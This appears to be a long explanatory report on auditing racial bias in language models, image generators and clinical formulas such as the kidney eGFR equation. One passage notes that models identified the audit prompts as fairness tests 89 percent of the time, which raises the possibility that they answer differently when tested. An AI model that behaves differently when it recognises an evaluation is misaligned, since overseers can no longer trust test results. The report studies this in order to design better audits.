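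Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The study used just 12 base profiles in each field, and its results do not rule out small gaps like those Gao and colleagues found in some models.

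The format of the question mattered about as much as race. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial group. When the four applications differed only in the name, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race.

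The models may also have recognised the test. When asked what these near-identical comparisons were for, they described a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used a second design in which the candidates' qualifications varied and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models described this version as a fairness test in only 2 percent of their answers. To check that their method could find a bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

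Young and Matthews compared how names and stated racial or ethnic labels affect models' decisions about pain treatment, an area where doctors have long undertreated Black and Hispanic patients. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings were equal across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because one part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

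### Dialect prejudice

Tests with dialect have usually found more bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same message spoken in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and a second set of tweets in the two dialects whose meanings did not match. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

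All 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with worse traits than people had ascribed to African Americans in any survey since 1933. When prompts named African Americans instead of using the dialect, the models' associations were much more positive. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent and 22.8 percent, respectively.

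No court decides cases this way, so these figures show an association and do not predict real verdicts. Hofmann and colleagues also found that training with human feedback improved GPT-3.5's associations with African Americans when the group was named, but left its associations with the dialect unchanged. They tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. But models can also be biased against dialects with no racial association. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found biases that were mostly moderate to large and had the same direction under three wordings of the prompt.

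Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from prestige. They rewrote 260 sentences in four varieties of English and had ten open models score adjectives for a tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing 582,400 scores. Compared with standard American English, the models were on average about 17 percent more likely to give a negative adjective to a speaker of African American English and 13 percent more likely to give one to a speaker of Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15 percent less likely to give one to a speaker of Nigerian Standard English, a prestigious variety. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English point to the same nationality, so prestige must account for part of the difference between them.

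Abdullah and Orji also report that the models penalised neighbours and roommates who used Nigerian Standard English. That conclusion looks mistaken. It rests on an average across both good and bad adjectives, and that average is low mainly because the models gave these speakers fewer bad adjectives.

The effects are also small. Swapping a trivial detail, such as whether someone likes red or blue, changed the scores nearly as much as dialect did. In the roommate test, Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, so some of the change may reflect the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

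These studies do not necessarily contradict the hiring tests. Hofmann and colleagues and Abdullah and Orji mostly measured the probability of words, while Vohra and Ravikiran measured ratings and decisions about applications that included real qualifications. A model could associate a dialect with laziness and still give enough weight to a degree and ten years' experience to shortlist both applicants.

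### How another signal changes the answer

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether changing only the signal of race could reverse a result. For each of three models and three kinds of advice, they compared the answers given to Black and white users under every signal. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one signal would not have seen this disagreement, and would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction 32 percent of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, because the signals are not equally realistic.

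Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open models on subjects such as politics and religion. The models refused more requests when users stated that they were Black. They refused almost no requests written in African American English, but answered them in a more negative tone. Part of the dialect effect may come from other changes in wording, because the dialect version asked for help and the plain version did not.

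The surrounding text can have a similar effect even when the signal stays the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found, in a recruitment test with stated labels, that models favoured non-White candidates when the job advert used inclusive language and marked them down when it stressed cultural fit. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) found more bias when models compared tweets in two dialects than when they judged each alone. Naming the dialects made the bias worse, whereas naming the racial group had improved the associations in Hofmann and colleagues' study.

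### Reading race from generated pictures

To test an image generator, the tester classifies the faces it produces and compares their racial mix with that of a reference population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts based on occupations, places and surnames, which American courts and agencies accept as evidence in discrimination cases. The researchers wrote 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", and requested 100 images per prompt from each of three generators, or 45,000 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each face White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Other.

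The distance between these labels and census figures is half the sum of the absolute differences for each group. If a city is 60 percent White, 20 percent Black and 20 percent Asian, and the images are labeled 80, 5 and 15 percent, the distance is (20 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 20 percentage points, or 0.20. With 100 images, even a generator that matched the city's proportions would have a distance of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 by chance.

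| Generator | Average distance from census | Average lightness of faces labelled Black (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 |

All three generators produced too few Black faces compared with the US census. Stable Diffusion's results were furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, so a tester who measured only skin tone might have ranked it first. Its share of Asian faces was also higher than in the US population, but this error would be smaller if measured against the world population.

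The classifier could also change the result. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the images, and agreement among them and Gemini on which faces were Hispanic was only 0.46 on a kappa scale. Gemini often labelled faces Hispanic that the researchers saw as White. Suppose a town is 60 percent White and 40 percent Hispanic, and a generator produces 80 White and 20 Hispanic faces. If the classifier labels a quarter of the White faces Hispanic, it will count 60 White and 40 Hispanic faces, and the measured distance from the town's population will be zero instead of 0.20.

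Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested image generators with prompts that give no hint of race. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 each made 400 pictures from each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all with the word "photorealistic". A program called DeepFace labelled 96.4 percent of the 3,200 faces White. It labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 faces Black and none of Gemini's.

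The two generators' faces were almost the same by race, at 95.9 and 96.9 percent White, but differed in skin tone. For "a person", Gemini's faces were on average more than 1.6 steps darker than GPT's on the ten-step Monk scale. Gemini may have drawn more people with medium skin whom DeepFace labelled White. Makeup could also explain the difference, because 94 percent of Gemini's people were women, often with visible blusher, while 71 percent of GPT's were men. Human labels on a sample of the images would help to distinguish these explanations.

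A tester also has to decide what mix of people would be right. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that users should state a target, such as equal shares or the real make-up of an occupation, and measure how far the pictures are from it. Their own system often writes race labels into prompts, because employment statistics use them, but checks the results by skin tone. They acknowledge that a set of pictures could match the racial target without matching any particular mix of skin tones.

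### Simulated patients and a label used badly

In the tests of hiring and pain care, a fair model should give the same answer whatever the person's race, but a model that simulates a population can be wrong if it ignores race. For example, real groups differ in how often they report symptoms of depression, and researchers and companies may use simulated patients to train or test mental health software.

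In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) assigned four inexpensive models a race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and asked each to fill in questionnaires as such a person statistically would. The 28,800 responses covered 120 combinations of these traits. Keough compared the models' scores on a depression questionnaire, which run from 0 to 24, with scores from a large US health survey.

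| Difference from White adults | Real survey | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The simulated differences for Black and Hispanic patients were too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference for Asian patients remained. The average for Black patients hides opposite errors. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 scored them 0.39 and 0.56 points lower than White patients, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.2 points higher. Half the models got the direction of the difference right, but none got its size right.

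The real gaps between groups are small, and the models made a larger error by exaggerating depression in every group Keough could compare, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. About 18 percent of the simulated patients scored high enough to suggest treatment, compared with 7.5 percent of real adults. A clinician reading one case at a time would probably not notice the exaggeration, since 97 percent of the simulated patients with high scores had at least one of the core symptoms required for a diagnosis of depression. A developer who tested a screening tool on these patients could conclude that Black and white patients have equal needs, because the simulation had removed the difference.

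### What a report needs for someone to repeat the test

- The exact version of the model, the provider, the date and all settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering.
- The full text of every prompt, with every name and dialect version and the method of choosing them.
- The answer format (a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking) and the order in which candidates appeared.
- The number of base cases, names per group and repeats. A million requests built from 12 résumés are still a test of 12 résumés.
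- How often the model's answer changes when the tester runs an identical prompt again, and how often the model recognises each signal as intended.
- Every planned comparison with its interval, the correction for multiple tests and the smallest gap the test could detect. Results for each signal belong in separate rows, because an average could cancel out opposite effects.
- For pictures, the number of images per prompt, the number discarded, the classifier and its instructions, its agreement with human raters for each category, and the reference population.
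- The original answers or images, so that another tester can apply a different classifier to them.

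## Deciding whether race should be an input to a formula

Hiring software and chatbots usually receive no race label, but some medical formulas use one to calculate their result, a practice known as race adjustment. The best-documented case is the formula that estimates how well a person's kidneys work. A difference of a few points in its result can determine when a patient starts to move up the queue for a transplant.

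### How the kidney equation used race

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. A rate below 60 usually means chronic kidney disease. To measure GFR directly, a clinic has to infuse a chemical and track how fast it leaves the body, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

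In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published the equation that American guidelines later recommended. For a man with a raised creatinine level, in milligrams per decilitre, it is:

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68, the equation gives an estimated GFR of 18.0 if his record says he is white and 20.9 if it says he is Black. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis need a GFR of 20 or less to start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant. The Black man would not qualify until his kidney function fell to a level that would give a white man an estimate of 17.3. If his GFR fell by 3 points a year, he would start waiting about 11 months later than a white man with the same blood test results.

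The researchers added the term because Black participants in their data had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without the term, the equation would have treated the extra creatinine as a sign of kidney damage. The cause of the difference is still unclear. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which race still mattered after they adjusted for several other influences on creatinine.

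One objection is that the race labels are poorly defined. An older equation, MDRD, raised Black patients' estimates by 21 percent. According to Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware's *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, staff in the study used to develop it assigned participants' race without explicit criteria, probably from skin colour. In the studies used to develop the 2009 equation, most participants reported their own race. Both equations accept only two answers for race, so a man with one Black parent and one white parent could get an estimate of 18.0 or 20.9 from the same blood test, depending on which answer is entered. In *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, two Brazilian medical societies add that the equation has no rule for people who decline to state a race.

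The adjustment also worked badly outside the United States. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* tested it on 266 Black people in Britain. The 2009 equation overestimated their GFR by a median of 20 points with the race term and 7 points without it. With the term, 56 percent of estimates were within 30 percent of the measured value, compared with 77 percent without it. The "non-Black" category also has problems. Preliminary data cited in *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* showed that the equation overestimated GFR in Indian patients too.

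Two analyses of the same group of American patients reached opposite conclusions about the race term. Zelnick and colleagues found that removing it made the equation more accurate for Black participants whose measured GFR was under 45. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* found no bias with the term included among participants whose estimated GFR was under 45. Selecting by estimated GFR is sounder, because selecting people for a low measurement picks out those whose measurement is low compared with their estimate, which makes the estimates look too high. The same apparent error showed up among non-Black participants selected by measured GFR. An auditor should group patients by the formula's output, because that is the number a doctor has when making the decision.

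### Taking the term out

Some hospitals deleted the 1.159 multiplier and used the same formula for Black patients as for everyone else. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared this with a new equation, fitted to the same data as the 2009 one but without race. They tested both on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose GFR other researchers had measured directly. The table gives the median error in points.

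| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The 2021 equation divides the error between the groups but does not reduce the difference between their errors. It gives the 50-year-old man an estimate of 19.2 whatever his race, so he qualifies to build up waiting time. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black people in the data used to fit the equation, each group's error changed, but not the difference between them. Removing race made that difference larger. The old equation made Black patients look healthier than non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, and the new one makes them look sicker.

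These average errors are small next to the errors for individuals. With each of the three equations, 85 to 90 percent of estimates were within 30 percent of the measured value. A patient with an estimate of 20 could therefore easily have a true GFR from 15 to 29, so the estimate is a weak basis for a strict cutoff. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR under 30, so the test provides little evidence of how the equations perform for Black patients close to the transplant threshold.

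Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the race term. He says the original equations led to the same treatment advice for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. This is only roughly true, since the old equation's errors still differed by 3.2 points between the two groups in the test. He also notes that the new equation is projected to remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. If those adults are ill, they may miss treatment that would slow the disease.

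A second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, avoids most of this dispute. The kidneys also clear cystatin C from the blood, and recorded race does not affect the accuracy of equations based on it. When Inker and colleagues combined it with creatinine and left race out, the errors were smaller and differed less between groups, and more than 90 percent of estimates were within 30 percent of the measured value. But few laboratories used cystatin C routinely in 2021. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the 2021 creatinine equation.

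### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, barred hospitals from using race-adjusted estimates of kidney function for OPTN purposes. A rule that took effect on January 5, 2023 then required hospitals to search their lists for Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and backdate their waiting time (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*). To backdate a candidate's waiting time, the hospital needs evidence of an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment (Organ Donation Alliance, 2023).

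By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, a number equal to about 37 percent of the 56,344 Black candidates in a national study by Khazanchi and colleagues. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years. The mean was higher, at 2.4 years, because some candidates gained far more, up to 21 years. The gains totaled 51,061 years.

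The rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (interval 3.5 to 7.0) and no significant change among others. The study compared trends before and after the rule, so something else that changed for Black candidates at the same time could have contributed. But only transplants from deceased donors rose, as expected if waiting time was the cause, because a kidney from a living donor to a relative bypasses the queue. Moving some candidates up the queue must move others down, but there are more than twice as many candidates of other races as Black candidates, so any loss to each of them would be small and hard to detect.

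The correction also depends on a race label. Only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). If a laboratory recorded a man of mixed race as Black and the transplant hospital registered him as white, he would have received the higher estimate but no correction. Poff asked the network's board to make hospitals document how they confirm each candidate's race, but let hospitals choose the method, although people who commented on the plan had warned against excluding candidates of mixed background.

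The rule also cannot help patients who died before it took effect or never reached the list. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action that blames the United Network for Organ Sharing for the longer waits. The organisation has asked to be dropped from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. But an organisation that sets a cutoff for a score has good reason to check how others calculate it.

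### Lung tests and who counts as impaired

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Software compares the result with a prediction for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Older reference equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black people. Suppose they predict 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, while a race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 for both. Suppose also that a clinic treats any result under 80 percent of the prediction as impaired.

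| Air blown out | White reference | Black reference | Race-neutral reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 litres | 72.5%, impaired | 85.3%, normal | 78.4%, impaired |
| 3.1 litres | 77.5%, impaired | 91.2%, normal | 83.8%, normal |

When the clinic stops using race, a Black man who blows out 2.9 litres is reclassified from normal to impaired, and a white man who blows out 3.1 litres is reclassified from impaired to normal. The Black man may now qualify for treatment or disability benefits, but a fire service that requires normal lungs may turn him down, and a surgeon may decide that he has too little lung function to have part of a lung removed for cancer. The white man faces the opposite changes. An employer or surgeon who keeps the old cutoff now applies a different rule to both men without having decided to, even though their lungs haven't changed.

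The right reference depends on why average lung function differs between racial groups. If polluted air or poor housing has damaged Black people's lungs, a lower reference hides that damage by counting it as normal. If part of the difference comes from body proportions, a race-neutral reference will label some healthy people impaired. A clinic could account for proportions by measuring sitting height instead of recording race.

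Hospitals are moving to race-neutral reference values for lung tests at different speeds. CERCA, a coalition of New York health systems, says it persuaded the American Thoracic Society to update its advice on race-based spirometry. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* reports that five of the eight CERCA institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that health systems around Philadelphia have made the change, and have also removed race adjustments from a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and from guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more medical specialties are making similar changes.

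### When leaving race out makes the errors worse

Removing race from a formula can also reduce care for the patients the change is meant to help. Kennedy's *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities* describes a study in which researchers built four models to predict whether colorectal cancer would return in 4,230 patients of a Southern California health system. The model without race had higher false negative rates and worse calibration for racial and ethnic minority patients than for white patients. Doctors who relied on it might check some patients less often because the model had missed their risk.

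Adding race made the false negative rates more equal and improved calibration. Letting the effect of each clinical factor differ by race did not improve fairness, and neither did fitting a separate model for each group. The researchers suspect that some groups were too small for these methods. Race therefore carried useful information about recurrence in this health system, but the comparison does not reveal what that information was.

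*New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, by Madhusoodanan, describes a study by Zink and colleagues of 77,836 adults in the American South, about two-thirds of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of colorectal cancer and more likely not to know whether they had one, but they developed the cancer more often. Their family histories were probably less complete, partly because their relatives had had less access to health care. When Zink and colleagues left race out of a risk calculator, it flagged fewer Black participants as high risk and predicted their cancers less well.

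An example shows how including race in a formula can correct for missing records. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients. In each group, 200 patients have a family history of cancer and a 10 percent risk of developing it, and the other 800 have a 2 percent risk. The clinic has recorded every white patient's family history but only half of the positive histories among Black patients.

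| Patients with no recorded family history | Number | Expected cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Black | 900 | 26 | 2.9% |
| Both, without race in the model | 1,700 | 42 | 2.5% |

A blank family history entry means a higher risk for a Black patient than for a white one. With a screening threshold of 2.7 percent estimated risk, the clinic would invite all 900 Black patients with a blank entry if its model included race, and none of them if it didn't. Those 900 include 100 with an affected relative nobody recorded. But the race term also raises the estimate for a Black patient who knows that no relative had the disease. Zink said that race adjustment might not be needed when a patient is certain of their family history. A better form would distinguish "no affected relatives" from "don't know", and the model could use that answer in place of race.

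The kidney and colorectal cases don't contradict each other. Including race in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, while including it in the colorectal cancer models made some Black patients look more at risk and brought care sooner. A general rule for or against using race in formulas would be wrong in one of these cases.

### Deleting the label leaves information behind

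Computer scientists call it redundant encoding when the remaining inputs, such as postal codes, still reveal a deleted label. The textbook argument is that many weak clues add up. Suppose a clue is 1.2 times as common among Black people as among white people, in a population with equal numbers of each. One such clue raises the probability that a person is Black from 50 to 55 percent. Twenty independent clues that all suggest the person is Black raise it to 97 percent. But if the 20 clues all reflect one underlying fact, such as low income, the probability stays at 55 percent.

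Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the argument on the health records of over 7.7 million American patients. They kept the 5.2 million with a surname and a single self-reported race, and trained a model to predict race from names and addresses, the same information that BISG uses. They then added more than 1,000 other items, including insurance, allergies, blood pressure, diagnoses and procedures. They chose some of the diagnoses for their known links with race, which should have made the extra data more predictive of race.

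The extra data raised the model's average AUPRC across six racial groups only slightly, from 0.585 to 0.621, where 1 is perfect. Medical data without names and addresses never predicted race as well as names and addresses alone. Even those left a lot of uncertainty, especially for small groups. The model correctly identified 72 percent of Asian patients but only 7 percent of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Cheng and colleagues conclude that, at least in this setting, collecting more data does not make race easy to predict.

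Their result weakens the strongest version of the argument but does not make a race-blind formula safe. A model can produce unequal results even if its inputs don't reliably predict any individual's race. For example, a loan score that relies on addresses treats segregated neighbourhoods differently, even if inferring residents' race from their addresses would often give the wrong answer. It can also be hard to guess which variables best predict race. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgages in which the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

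Models can predict a patient's race much better from medical images than from ordinary medical records. Gichoya and colleagues, as summarised by Cheng and colleagues, trained models that predicted self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Another team's model reached 0.83 in distinguishing Black from white patients by their clinical notes, a task more than 40 doctors failed with the same notes. But models could not reliably predict race from heart ultrasounds, and their apparent success depended on how age and sex were distributed in the data.

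A hospital cannot make an X-ray model race-blind by removing race labels from its inputs, because models can detect race from the image itself. A doctor who looks at the same image may not notice what the model has detected. This does not prove that a diagnostic model uses race, since a model can detect something without relying on it. To find out whether patients are affected, the hospital has to compare error rates between groups, so it needs to keep the race labels it removed from the inputs.

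### What the law counts as a proxy

American law discourages developers from using race as an input but gives them little guidance on variables that stand in for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, finds no agreed definition of a racial proxy among courts or programmers. Courts have followed two approaches. Under one, a variable is a proxy if it is functionally equivalent to race, so a company that uses it is discriminating deliberately. Under the other, courts look for a strong correlation with race that produces unequal results, and a judge has to decide how much inequality is too much.

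Courts have been inconsistent about which variables they treat as proxies for race. They have called location and ancestry proxies, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles, even though both are strongly associated with race. Correlation alone cannot settle whether a variable is a proxy. Black participants in the kidney studies had higher creatinine on average, so a strict correlation test would make creatinine a racial proxy and bar a kidney formula from using its most informative measure of kidney function. A workable test also has to account for what else the variable measures and whether the decision needs it.

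The choice between the two ideas matters more in lending now that the CFPB's rule excludes disparate-impact claims under the ECOA, because functional equivalence is now the main way to challenge a proxy under that law. A lender that uses ZIP codes would argue that they predict repayment, and a borrower would have to show that the lender was using them in place of race.

Some economists try to avoid defining race by removing its influence from every input. A simple version subtracts the group's average from each applicant's figure. If white applicants earn $60,000 on average and Black applicants $40,000, a Black applicant on $45,000 scores 5,000 and a white applicant on $62,000 scores 2,000. The lender has to know every applicant's race to do this, which is what it was trying to avoid. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a deeper objection, that race cannot be cleanly separated from variables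 such as ancestry, religion and birthplace because officials used them to decide people's race. The court that asked whether Bhagat Singh Thind was white described him by his caste, his "full Indian blood" and his birthplace.

Other researchers examine the formula's results instead of its inputs. The article favors this approach but notes that someone still has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable, and that programmers now often make that decision without having to justify it as a judge would. This criticism is fair, though it applies to any audit, and it is a reason to make the company record its choice and its reasons where a regulator can read them.

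### Questions to answer before adding or removing race

1. **What does race stand for in this formula?** The developer should name a mechanism, such as a difference in a blood marker, a gap in family histories or exposure to pollution. "It improves accuracy" is not enough, because a race term fitted to records that miss illness in Black patients will underestimate their risk.

2. **Can the formula use a direct measurement instead?** The developer can add the measurement and see how much the race term shrinks. In the kidney equations, the multiplier for Black patients was 1.159 with creatinine alone and 1.080 once the equation included cystatin C, so the second test replaced about half of what race had contributed. If a test costs too much to give to everyone, a hospital can reserve it for patients close to a cutoff, where it is most likely to change the decision.

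3. **Who gains and who loses at the threshold?** The developer should count how many people in each group cross the cutoff when race goes in or out, and find out from measured results or later illness how many of them the formula now classifies correctly. One formula often serves several decisions, so each needs its own count.

| Decision | Likely effect on Black patients of removing race |
|---|---|
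| Waiting time for a kidney | Starts earlier |
| Dose of a drug that the kidneys clear | Lower, which is safer if the kidneys are weak but may be too little if they are not |
| Disability benefits for lung disease | More people qualify |
| Lung surgery or a job that requires healthy lungs | Fewer people qualify |
| Colorectal cancer screening, with incomplete family histories | Fewer invitations and more missed cancers |

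If using race in a formula has conflicting effects on different decisions, a hospital can use one estimate and set a separate cutoff for each decision. A formula without race still needs to be checked separately for each group, as tests of the PREVENT heart-risk equations showed.
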